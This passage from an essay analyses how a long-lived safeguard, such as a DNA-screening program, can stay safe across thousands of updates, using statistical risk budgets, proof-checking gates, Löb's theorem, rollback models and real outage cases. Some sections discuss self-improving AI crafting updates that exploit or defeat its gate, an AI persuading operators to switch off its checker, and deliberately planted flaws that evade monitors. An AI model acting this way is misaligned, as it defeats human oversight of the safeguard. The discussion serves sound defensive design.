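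Their main theorem applies the union bound to a series of such tests. If the kth test has an allowance α_k, and all the allowances add up to at most δ, then the chance that the system ever makes a false acceptance is at most δ. This follows because, whatever happened earlier, the chance that the kth candidate is no better and still passes is at most α_k, and these chances add up to at most δ. Neither step assumes that the tests are independent, so a designer can use the results of every earlier test when choosing the next candidate. Choosing candidates this way would invalidate many ordinary statistical procedures.

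If the scoring rule also stays the same, and only accepted updates change the system, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average score never falls. A safeguard can't fully rely on this extra guarantee, because the scoring rule has to change as new dangerous sequences appear.

Every test must use up its allowance, even if the candidate fails or a power cut interrupts the test, and a restart must not reset the count. The system also must not be able to modify the test procedure, the test data or the record of the remaining budget. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer, and their guarantee assumes that it works correctly. Over millennia, that layer also decays and needs updates, and the certificates do not cover those updates.

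### Sharing out the 1%

If the number of tests is unknown, one valid schedule gives the kth test an allowance of

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]

These add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). In the sum, each −1/(k + 1) cancels the start of the next term, leaving only the 1 from the first term.

Suppose the example safeguard tests and accepts one update every 1.4 years, 7,000 in all, and devotes its whole 1% risk budget to false acceptances, though in reality decay would need a share. With equal shares, each update gets about 1.4 in a million. On the open-ended schedule, the first update gets 0.5%, the first ten together get 91% of the budget, and the 7,000th gets about 2 in 10 billion.

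It sounds hopeless to test an update to a standard of 2 in 10 billion, but the allowance is much cheaper to lower than it looks. Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is enough for a simple test with a sample size fixed in advance:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the candidate's true advantage in average score, and β is the chance that the test wrongly rejects a candidate that good. Suppose μ is 0.01, which for a screening program could mean one more correct decision per hundred orders, and β is 10%. The first update on the open-ended schedule then needs about 290,000 comparisons, and the 7,000th needs about 780,000. Because n depends on the logarithm of α, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of only 2.7 while the allowance shrinks by a factor of 25 million.

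The choice of schedule still makes a difference, as the same formula shows for four ways of dividing the 1%:

| Schedule | Allowance for the 7,000th update | Comparisons it needs | Valid after 7,000 updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.4 in a million | 540,000 | No |
| Budget/[k(k + 1)] | 2 in 10 billion | 780,000 | Yes |
| Half as much for each update as for the last | 1 in 10^2109 | 100 million | Yes |
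| Half the budget for the first 7,000 updates, a quarter for the next 7,000, and so on, with equal shares inside each block | 0.7 in a million | 560,000 | Yes |

Halving the risk allowance at every update wastes most of the budget on the first few updates. Halving it once every 7,000 updates requires only about 4% more evidence than giving each update an equal share, and the budget never runs out. Designers who can guess the right order of magnitude for the number of updates can therefore leave the series open-ended with very little extra evidence.

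The number of comparisons needed depends much more on the size of the improvement than on the schedule. Detecting an advantage of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many comparisons as detecting one of 0.01, so the 7,000th update on the open-ended schedule would need 78 million. Each comparison requires a fresh order for which someone knows the right decision. If the supply of these orders can't keep growing, approvals will eventually stop.

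### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a small problem where they could calculate the true effect of every update. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and its score was the share it got right to within a set tolerance. Each update changed how finely the program sliced the curves. The researchers ran each gate 2,000 times, and each run started from a mediocre setting and had 40 rounds of proposals.

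All the gates that could accept anything first screened each proposal on eight cases. One gate adopted whatever passed the screening. Another added a confirmation test with a 5% allowance for each update, and a third divided a 5% budget over the whole run on the open-ended schedule. For the looser of two tolerances, the results were:

| Gate | Runs with at least one false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
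|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% allowance for each update | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening on eight cases was not enough, and every run in which it went wrong included at least one update that actually did harm. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer a shared budget to a separate 5% allowance for each update, since neither gate made a mistake. With the stricter tolerance, the screening made no mistakes either.

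A second experiment used simulated updates, some useful, some harmful and some with no effect. Here the shared budget did reduce false acceptances, which occurred in 0.15 to 0.20% of runs, against 3.35 to 3.95% with a separate allowance for each update. Almost all the difference came from updates that had no effect. At most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update with separate allowances, and none did with the shared budget. But the shared budget needed more comparisons in every setting and ended with lower scores, because it rejected more of the useful updates.

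These runs had only 40 rounds. Over 7,000 updates, a separate 5% allowance for each would permit up to 350 false acceptances if no candidate were better than the version it replaced, while the shared budget would still keep the chance of even one at or below 5%. The experiments are consistent with that difference but too short to show it.

Wu and colleagues also ran their gate on a real image classifier, though for only two updates. The first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second looked 0.4 points better on the data used to select it. On fresh data, it corrected 401 of its parent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. A candidate's advantage is often larger on the data used to select it than on fresh data, because choosing the best of several candidates also selects for luck.

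### Bio-creep

Wu and colleagues' test is meant to accept only improvements, so a replacement that is exactly as good as the current version can pass only by mistake. This is a problem for maintenance, such as when a chip factory closes and the safeguard needs an equivalent chip. Maintenance often calls for a *non-inferiority test*, which accepts a candidate if it is not worse than the current version by more than a set margin.

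Repeated use of such tests can cause what medical regulators call *bio-creep*. A new drug may pass despite being slightly worse than the one it replaces, so after several rounds the approved drug may be much worse than the original. The same could happen to a screening program that catches 99.9% of dangerous orders, if each update is allowed a margin of 0.01 percentage points. If 1,000 successive updates each used up the whole margin, the program would catch only 89.9%.

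Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. It was considering letting companies update their software without a new review each time, as long as they followed a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues imagined a company that regularly proposes new models, some possibly worse than the last, and a protocol that approves or rejects each one using data from patients seen after the proposal.

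One study compared four protocols for approving model updates. The first two allow the same chance of error at every test. One of them tests each new model against the first approved model, so a later update can undo all the progress since then without breaking the rule. The other tests each new model against the current one, which lets small losses build up. The remaining two protocols control errors over the whole series. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad, with a similar limit on bad choices of the model used for comparison.

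Feng and colleagues simulated the protocols for the simple case in which the patients and the data source do not change. Bio-creep occurred regularly under both protocols with a constant allowance. The two protocols that controlled errors over the series limited it and approved nearly as many beneficial updates as the other two.

A safeguard that must never fail needs a limit on the number of bad approvals, not just on their proportion. If the expected number over the whole series is at most 0.01, the chance of any bad approval is at most 1%. A 5% limit on the proportion would allow 350 bad approvals among 7,000.

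That protocol also stops the margins from adding up. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model, not only the latest one. Approving a version that is slightly worse than its predecessor but much worse than the first version therefore counts as bad. In the screening program, the same rule would protect skills that later versions gained, such as catching toxins discovered after the first version, because new versions would be compared with those versions too.

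A designer who compared each new version only with the latest one would have to ration the margins instead. If the screening program may lose at most 0.1 percentage points in total, the kth update could get a margin of 0.1/[k(k + 1)] points. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the margin rather than logarithmically, so the 7,000th margin would be far too small to test.

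### What an average leaves out

All of these certificates concern average performance, which a catastrophic flaw may hardly affect. Suppose an update makes the screening program right on one more order in every hundred, but also makes it let through one particular toxin, which appears in one order in 10 million. The update is better on average, so accepting it isn't a false acceptance and uses none of the risk budget. In 780,000 randomly chosen test orders, the toxin has only about a 7.5% chance of appearing. If it did appear, it would count as one lost comparison among thousands of wins.

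Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses. A 1% budget for false acceptances therefore does not limit the safeguard's chance of failure to 1%. That chance could be lower, since most false acceptances in their simulations were harmless, or higher, since a properly certified update could be fatal. Random testing is also equally likely to check any order, whereas an attacker would search for the one that the program gets wrong.

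## Checking an update before it is installed

Dividing a risk budget helps only if some gate can stay within its share. An *evidence-based gate* accepts an update if the evidence that it is safe, such as test results, a classifier's score or a reviewer's opinion, is strong enough. The statistical test of Wu and colleagues is an example. A *proof-based gate* accepts an update only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe. A small program can check the proof line by line.

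Designers can make an evidence-based gate as strict as they like. A stricter gate lets through fewer flawed updates but also rejects more sound ones. A proof-based gate has no such setting. If the specification and the checking program are right, it never accepts an unsafe update, but it also rejects every safe update that nobody has proved safe.

### What strictness costs

Scrivens argues that an evidence-based gate usually can't keep the sum of its false acceptance rates finite and also go on accepting safe changes forever, because the evidence for safe and unsafe changes overlaps. Suppose the gate gives every proposed change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves of the same width. The *separation* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At a separation of 1, a cutoff halfway between the averages accepts 69% of safe changes and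 31% of unsafe ones. If the gate may accept only one unsafe change in a million, the cutoff has to be so high that only 87 safe changes in a million pass.

To turn this into a theorem, let δ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change and s the chance that it accepts a safe one. Some scores are more common among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If no score were more than C times as common, s could never exceed C × δ, and a finite sum of the δs would mean a finite sum of the acceptance rates. Bell curves break this simple argument, because a high enough score can be any number of times more common among safe changes. But such scores are rare, and Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives nearly the same result:

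s ≤ C × δ^β

Here β is below 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 1 if C is large enough. At a separation of 1, C = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are sufficient.

Suppose the nth change has an allowance of c/n^p, with p above 1 so that the allowances have a finite sum. If the change is safe, the chance of accepting it is at most C × c^β/n^(pβ). With β close enough to 1, pβ is also above 1, so these chances have a finite sum too, and the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes however long it runs.

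The example's open-ended schedule, 0.01/[k(k + 1)], shrinks in this way. At a separation of 1, the safeguard would accept at most about 0.45 proposals on average over its entire existence, even if every proposal were safe.

The exception is schedules that shrink more slowly than any power of this kind but still have a finite sum, such as Scrivens's example, 1/(n ln² n). Raising these allowances to a power below 1 makes their sum infinite, so the bound no longer forces acceptances to stop. The best possible gate could then in principle meet both conditions.

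Scrivens therefore adds a result that covers every schedule for a fixed number of proposals. A gate accepts the most safe changes when it divides its total allowance equally among the proposals. The next table gives the expected number of acceptances if every proposal is safe and the separation is 1. Scrivens calculated the figures for a total allowance of 1.0, and the same formula gives the figures for 0.01.

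| Proposals | Accepted with a total allowance of 1.0 | Accepted with a total allowance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 87 | 2 |

A proof-based gate that accepted half of all safe proposals would accept 500,000 out of a million. Scrivens compares this with the figure of 87, but that figure assumes an allowance of 1.0, which is not a safety limit. Under the example's 1% limit, the figure is 2.

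### Could a safeguard avoid starvation?

The allowances limit how often the gate would err under the harsh assumption that every proposal is unsafe. In the example, only one update in 10,000 has a flaw, so 7,000 updates would contain 0.7 flaws on average with no gate. Leaving decay aside, a gate can reduce this to 0.01 if it is 70 times as likely to accept a sound update as a flawed one. At a separation of 1, a gate that selective accepts only one sound update in 4,700. At a separation of 2, it accepts 24% of them, so the safeguard needs about four proposals for each update it installs.

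The quality of the evidence therefore matters more than the schedule. Scrivens's main theorem assumes that this quality never changes, but a real gate can collect more evidence when its allowance shrinks. On the open-ended schedule, the 7,000th update needs 780,000 comparisons. With that many, the average score of an update that is better by 0.01 is at least 8.8 standard deviations from that of an update that is no better. This is why lowering the allowance did so little harm in Wu and colleagues' scheme.

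More testing helps separate sound updates from flawed ones only if the tests can reveal the flaw. The update that lets through one rare toxin, for example, has a 92.5% chance of looking exactly like a sound one after 780,000 random test orders. Even the most selective gate possible would be only 1.08 times as likely to accept the sound update as the flawed one, but the example requires it to be 70 times as likely.

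Wu and colleagues prove a matching result for tests like theirs. If no test result is more than C times as likely given the candidate's true quality as it would be for a candidate that is no better, then the chance of accepting the kth candidate is at most C times its allowance. The expected number of acceptances over an endless run is therefore at most C times the whole budget, which is finite, so acceptances eventually stop.

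The result gives no idea of when that would happen, because C can be as large as 2^512 for a test of 512 win-or-loss comparisons. The paper's calculations for such tests are more informative. With a budget of 5% and the open-ended schedule, its test accepts a candidate with a true advantage of 0.10 in 24% of cases if the candidate is the first, 5% if it is the tenth and 1% if it is the fortieth. The best possible test of that size would accept it in 62%, 15% and 4% of cases. According to the paper, larger tests could avoid the problem, but starting a fresh budget would not preserve the original guarantee without a separate argument.

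Starvation also requires safe and unsafe changes to overlap. A restoring update avoids it, because an exact comparison separates good copies from bad ones almost perfectly. Scrivens mentions other ways to avoid it, such as allowing only changes within a set that designers have verified beforehand.

The theorems come from a single-author preprint. The central result is easy to trust because, as Scrivens acknowledges, the inequality is standard and the proof is short. An extension to score distributions that change over time is weaker. For general schedules, its proof bounds the number of acceptances only by a quantity that grows with the number of steps, so it does not show that the total stays finite.

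### Trying both gates

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion preprint, reports tests of eighteen evidence-based gates on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. A program made random changes to the network, and the gates had to judge whether the robot would still avoid the obstacles. One gate, trained once at the start, accepted 37% of the unsafe changes and 42% of the safe ones. Another, retrained periodically, rejected everything after step 42. A gate that used a deeper network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but still failed to keep its false acceptances bounded.

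All eighteen classifiers failed, but this is only weak evidence about the theorem because they used ordinary cutoffs rather than a shrinking allowance. Most of them also worked from the network's parameters without running it, which is poor evidence. On three more complex simulated robots, the separation was only 0.06 to 0.09, too small for any usable cutoff to reach a factor of 70. Three other gates could simulate each changed controller in full, and two of them made no false acceptances.

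A full check of one change by simulation took 410 milliseconds, while the proof-based gate took 0.01 milliseconds. The gate only has to measure how far the new controller's parameters are from the current ones. Suppose the current controller never brings the robot closer than m to an obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. Then every controller within a distance of m/L from the current one is safe. In the robot experiment, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, so the safe distance was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

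Those changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had to judge. At the larger size, the proof-based gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million. The accepted changes also include safe ones that improve nothing. When Scrivens searched for real improvements within the safe distance, performance rose by about 3% before the search reached the limit.

To go further, the system has to run a full safety check on its new position and calculate a new safe distance. Scrivens did this ten times in a row with a simulated arm that had to avoid obstacles. In the run reported in detail, the arm's performance improved at first, but the best settings brought the arm close to the obstacles. The margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, the safe distance shrank with it, and performance stopped improving about halfway through. A proof-based gate can also run out of useful updates to approve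 if the improvements lead towards the limit of what is safe.

The gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 in one of five such runs. A sound proof would have excluded them, but Scrivens had estimated L from samples and added a safety factor. Scrivens could calculate a provable value of L for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but had only an estimate for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters.

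The language-model experiment also shows how much the gate's results depend on the definition of safety. The gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps on distance alone. The other 42 went to a full check, which tested the model's answers to ten adversarial prompts, and all 42 passed. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and so did the final model. The gate measured distance the same way in both experiments, but it certified only that a model was close to one that had passed the full check, and the ten-prompt check was too easy.

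### Updates written with the gate in mind

An AI that writes its own updates may learn what the gate accepts and exploit it, which random changes can't do. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the extreme case, treating each version of a system as a computer program and the gate as a program that must always stop and answer yes or no. A gate is *sound* if everything it accepts is a real improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. They prove that no gate can be both when the programs it judges may run for any length of time.

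Suppose the current version answers some question wrongly. The proof constructs a candidate that first runs the gate on itself, then answers that question wrongly if the gate accepts it and correctly if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no better than the current version or rejects an improvement.

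The same problem arises in the easier task of picking one improvement from a list of candidates, if the list contains any. Moser and colleagues construct a list that defeats a gate doing this. Letting the gate flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time does not help, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of coin flips and give the majority answer. Keeping the gate secret makes a candidate that defeats it harder to write, but such a candidate still exists, and every decision to accept or reject reveals something about the gate. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human.

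A safeguard does not need a gate that accepts every real improvement. A gate that rejects every update is sound, because it never accepts a bad one, but the safeguard also needs enough accepted updates to keep up with decay. A gate that checks proofs is sound by construction, though Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. It might still accept all the improvements the safeguard needs, particularly if designers write updates in a form that makes them easy to prove.

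Practical gates avoid the paradox by testing a fixed number of candidates and running each for a fixed number of steps. A candidate that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit and score nothing. Under these restrictions, exhaustive checking is sound and complete, but only for the *bounded score*, the score a program earns within the time limit.

The bounded score can rise while the true score falls. For example, a screening program might classify ten kinds of order correctly, but so slowly that every test times out. Its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update then makes it fast on one kind of order and wrong on another, so the scores become 1 and 9. After five updates like this, both scores are 5. The gate accepted each update because it raised the bounded score, and this can happen without anyone designing an update to fool the gate.

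Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting the system with a much longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the system that writes the updates adapts to the timing of the longer tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a related problem in AI agents that edit their own code. They saw a mismatch between an agent's score on a coding benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement, so a gate that always kept the top scorer could keep a poor starting point for later versions.

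Moser and colleagues also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify their three main theorems. The result about falling true scores is not among them, though its proof takes only a few lines.

### Why proof, and Löb's obstacle

The case for proof is the one Yudkowsky made: every update relies on the same axioms, so the risk that they are unsound counts only once. The same goes for the program that checks the proofs. Let q be the chance that the axioms or the checker are unsound, and r the risk that remains separately in each update. By the union bound, the total risk over N updates is at most

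q + N × r

If r is close to zero, the number of updates hardly matters.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents have to trust successors that use the same axioms. Suppose version A is considering such a successor, B. A cannot foresee every proof that B will find, so it would have to prove that B's reasoning is sound in general. That would also prove A's own reasoning sound, which Löb's theorem rules out if the axioms are consistent.

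*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that its own proofs of a statement are always right, it can also prove the statement. It can therefore trust itself only about statements it can already prove. For example, if the system could prove that its proofs of "releasing this pathogen is safe" are always right, it could go on to prove that releasing the pathogen is safe. If it trusted its own proofs about everything, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that rewrites its own code, which can't even confirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

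One way around this problem is to give each version slightly weaker axioms than the version that made it. The older version can then trust the newer one, because a stronger system can prove things about a weaker one that the weaker one can't prove about itself. A safeguard that expected 7,000 updates could start with 7,000 extra layers of axioms and lose one with each update. This works for a fixed number of updates, but an open-ended series would eventually use up the layers.

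Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoning that produces revisable estimates instead of proofs, and finds it plausible that a system that reasons this way could trust itself. Neither approach has a track record in working software.

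For a safeguard, the simplest answer is to keep the axioms, the specification and the checker where updates can't rewrite them. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly suggests restricting which parts of its own code the machine may change. B then never has to establish that its own proofs are trustworthy, because the same outside checker that approved B will examine whatever B proposes. The system can never adopt a better logic under this arrangement, but a safeguard has little need of one. Restoring updates can keep the checker itself in repair.

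Checking updates works only as long as the checker stays in place. Demski and colleagues stress that a capable AI must also have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself or by manipulating people. A proof about an update's code does not rule out the AI persuading its operators to switch the checker off.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified software gives some idea of the size of r, the risk that remains in each update after it has been proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that coordinate groups of computers and had been proved correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the coordination protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the rest were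 in the specifications and the verification tools. Some of the bugs could crash servers, return wrong results or undermine the verification.

So the proofs worked, and the errors were in the parts around them. For a safeguard, it matters which of these errors can occur again with each update. A bug in the verification tool belongs to q, because the same tool checks every update. A wrong specification belongs to q only while it stays the same. If an update needs a new specification or new connecting code, it brings a new chance of error, and proof then no longer keeps errors from accumulating.

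Updates that change what the safeguard does are the most likely to need a new specification. If all 7,000 updates in the example needed one, the chance of a fatal mistake in each specification could be at most 1.4 in a million to keep the total risk to about 1%. If only 100 needed one, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough.

Designers could reduce the number by looking for requirements that stay valid as the world changes. For example, they could require each new version to block every sequence that the previous version blocked. This requirement is the same for every update, so an error in it counts only once, and it would stop an update from letting through a toxin that the program used to catch. It would not guarantee that the program catches new toxins, and the program could never unblock a harmless sequence that it had blocked by mistake. After a few thousand updates, the program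 might be blocking a good deal of legitimate research.

### What proof costs and covers

Proving software correct used to take a great deal of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years verifying the 8,700-line core of an operating system, as described in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Their proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. If every proof took that much work, few designers would want to prove a new version every 1.4 years, let alone every few days.

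AI is changing how much work it takes to prove that a program is correct. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues asked AI models to write small programs in Lean, along with specifications and proofs. The best model wrote correct code for most tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but it completed fewer than one proof in twenty. Models have become much better at mathematics since then. A safeguard can also accept proofs from an AI that it doesn't trust, because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it. But the checker can't detect that a specification states the wrong requirement, so as proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in deciding what to prove.

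Much less can also be proved about a neural network than about ordinary code. In Scrivens's calculations, the provable safe distance was 0.009 for a network of 84 parameters and 0.00003 for one of 17,408. A test on the language model GPT-2 used an estimated L and a loose standard, which was that the model's predictions of text must not become more than twice as bad. All 50 changes inside the safe distance met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 changes outside it. Even in this test, the gate would have rejected mostly harmless changes.

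For the DNA screening system, nobody can write down exactly which sequences are dangerous. Engineers could prove that no order ships until the screening model has approved it, and that an update leaves this rule intact. They would have to rely on evidence, rather than proof, to judge whether the model recognizes a newly discovered toxin.

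## Detecting a bad update and rolling it back

Any gate that accepts enough updates to keep the safeguard current will sometimes accept a flawed one. Many flaws do nothing at first, although the running example has treated every flaw as fatal. If an update makes the screening program overlook one toxin, for example, the safeguard fails only when somebody orders that toxin. If engineers notice the gap before then, they can *roll back* the update, which means returning to an earlier version.

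### The three-state model

At any moment the safeguard is sound, contains a *latent flaw* (one that has not yet caused failure and that nobody has noticed), or has failed. A bad update introduces a latent flaw into a sound safeguard. Then either a monitor finds the flaw and a rollback makes the safeguard sound again, or the flaw causes failure. Failure is permanent, because the catastrophe has already happened.

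Let f be the yearly rate at which a latent flaw causes failure, and d the yearly rate at which monitors find it and engineers remove it. The chance that the flaw is still latent after t years is e^(−(f + d)t). In the next short interval dt it causes failure with probability f × dt. Adding up f × e^(−(f + d)t) × dt over all times gives the share of flaws that end in failure:

w = f/(f + d)

Suppose f is 0.1 and d is 10, so a flaw would take ten years on average to cause failure if nobody intervened, but monitors take about five weeks to find it. Then w is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%.

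Maintenance engineers have used a similar *delay-time model* since the 1980s, and *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces it to work by Christer in 1982. In this model, a machine develops a hidden defect some time before it breaks. In the version in *An asymptotical method to estimate the parameters of a deteriorating system* (2013), the operator repairs the machine when an inspection reveals the damage or when the machine fails, whichever comes first, whereas a safeguard's operators can repair it only before it fails.

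Rollback cuts the chance that an update is fatal from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. If the safeguard still updates every 1.4 years, the accumulated hazard from flawed updates over 10,000 years drops from 0.71 to 0.007. But decay contributes another 0.71, so the chance of failure over that period only falls from 76% to 51%.

To gain more, the safeguard has to update more often, which it can now do because each update carries less risk. With p × w in place of p, the best-interval formula gives an update about every seven weeks, or 71,000 in all, and a 13% chance of failure. False alarms add little risk. If the monitors wrongly undid one sound update in ten, the chance of failure would rise to at most about 14.5%.

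The constant rate f implies that a flaw is as likely to cause failure on its first day as on any later one. About one flaw in 3,650 would then cause failure within a day. If every flaw took at least a month to cause failure, a weekly inspection that missed nothing would catch them all in time. Designers should therefore ask how soon a flaw could cause failure, as well as how long it takes on average.

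### Flaws that the monitors cannot see

So far the monitors find every flaw eventually, if failure doesn't come first. Now let u be the share of flaws that they can never see. Over 10,000 years practically all of these end in failure, so

w = u + (1 − u) × f/(f + d)

If u is 1%, w doubles to about 2%. The best interval lengthens to ten weeks and the chance of failure rises from 13% to 18%. Faster monitors soon stop helping, as the next table shows for the best interval in each case:

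| Average time to find a visible flaw | Chance of failure if monitors can see every flaw | If they can't see 0.1% of flaws | If they can't see 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 13% | 14% | 18% |
| 4 days | 4.4% | 6.1% | 14% |
| 9 hours | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13% |

With 1% of flaws invisible, cutting the detection time from five weeks to nine hours leaves the chance of failure at 13%. Meeting the 1% target requires w to be about 1 in 20,000, so the invisible share must be smaller than that however fast the monitors are. Once monitors detect flaws within days, further effort should go toward the flaws they miss.

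Archivists face a similar problem with data that nobody reads for decades. According to *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, hidden damage builds up if an item is checked only when a user asks for it, so archives regularly read back everything they hold. A screening safeguard can likewise send itself test orders for every listed toxin and cancel them before production. These tests would reveal if an update had broken its ability to recognize a listed toxin, but not if it would miss a toxin that no one has listed.

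Deliberate flaws are even harder to detect, because someone who planted one would choose a sequence outside the test orders. u could be close to 100% for these flaws.

### Harm that a rollback does not undo

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. Like a screening program, the software has to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike updates its detection rules several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a rule that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the rule 78 minutes later, and machines that connected after that were unaffected.

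A faulty CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A machine that crashes whenever it starts may not stay up long enough to receive a correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97% of the usual number of Windows installations were online five days after the release, and about 99% after ten.

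The flaw was nearly five months old. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version of the software released in February defined a new type of rule with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Every rule of this type before July accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July rule required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list of inputs and crashed. The Content Validator, which CrowdStrike used to check rules before release, had approved the rule as if all 21 inputs would be supplied.

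CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why the company released the July rule so readily. The new type had passed a stress test in March, the company trusted its validator, and four earlier rules of the same type had worked. But none of those successes tested the 21st input. Withdrawing the rule removed the trigger, but the flaw remained until CrowdStrike corrected the program in the following weeks. Engineers who only undo the latest update may leave the underlying flaw in place, where something else could trigger it.

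Rolling back a bad update to the screening program cannot recall a pathogen that has already left the factory. Designers can allow more time to catch a flaw by holding every order for a few days before shipping. When a monitor finds a flaw, the safeguard rescreens all the orders it is still holding. Any flaw the monitors found within the holding period would then be harmless.

### Updates that break the way back

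NASA's Mars Global Surveyor operated for ten years, longer than any earlier spacecraft sent to Mars. In September 2005 its operators updated a setting that aimed the main antenna in emergencies, entering it with slightly different precision in each of two redundant control systems. The difference was too small to matter, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 they sent a correction. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the correction went to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction.

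The June upload caused no trouble for five months, until a routine command on 2 November drove a solar panel against its stop. The fault-protection system registered a stuck panel and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation that exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as overcharging and stopped charging it, and the remaining battery could not carry the load. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers could not diagnose the problem because the June upload had also left the antenna pointing away from Earth.

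The operators were trying to make two copies agree, as a restoring update does, but the update wrote to the wrong addresses and nobody caught the damage. A second full readout at any time in those five months might have revealed it. NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the board wanted more thorough reviews of non-routine changes to stored data before they are uploaded.

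The board also noted that NASA had cut staff and budgets as it extended the mission. It found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. A safeguard that had run for three thousand years without an incident would be an obvious candidate for similar cuts.

Normal operation never used the emergency antenna direction, so it could not reveal the error. Rollback tools can also contain errors that normal operation does not reveal. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, were changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling faulty rules. Engineers had used the killswitch before, but never on this kind of rule. According to Cloudflare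 (2025), using it this time triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for many years, and sites carrying about 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

After an earlier outage in November, Cloudflare's staff had also struggled to reach the tools they needed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company's own security systems kept people out and that some repair tools depended on services that were down. Customers had trouble changing their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had failed. By 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access to 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff.

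Drills reveal some hidden flaws, so a safeguard needs them for each emergency function. They have to cover unusual cases as well as common ones, since the killswitch had a good record until someone used it on a new kind of rule. Each drill also carries its own risk, as tests of standby equipment at nuclear plants do, so designers have to choose how often to run drills, just as they do for updates.

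### Working out what to undo

In the model, d is the total time from installation to repair, and detecting the symptom may be the quickest part. On 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), an automated test detected a problem three minutes after the first errors. Engineers replaced the faulty file about three hours later.

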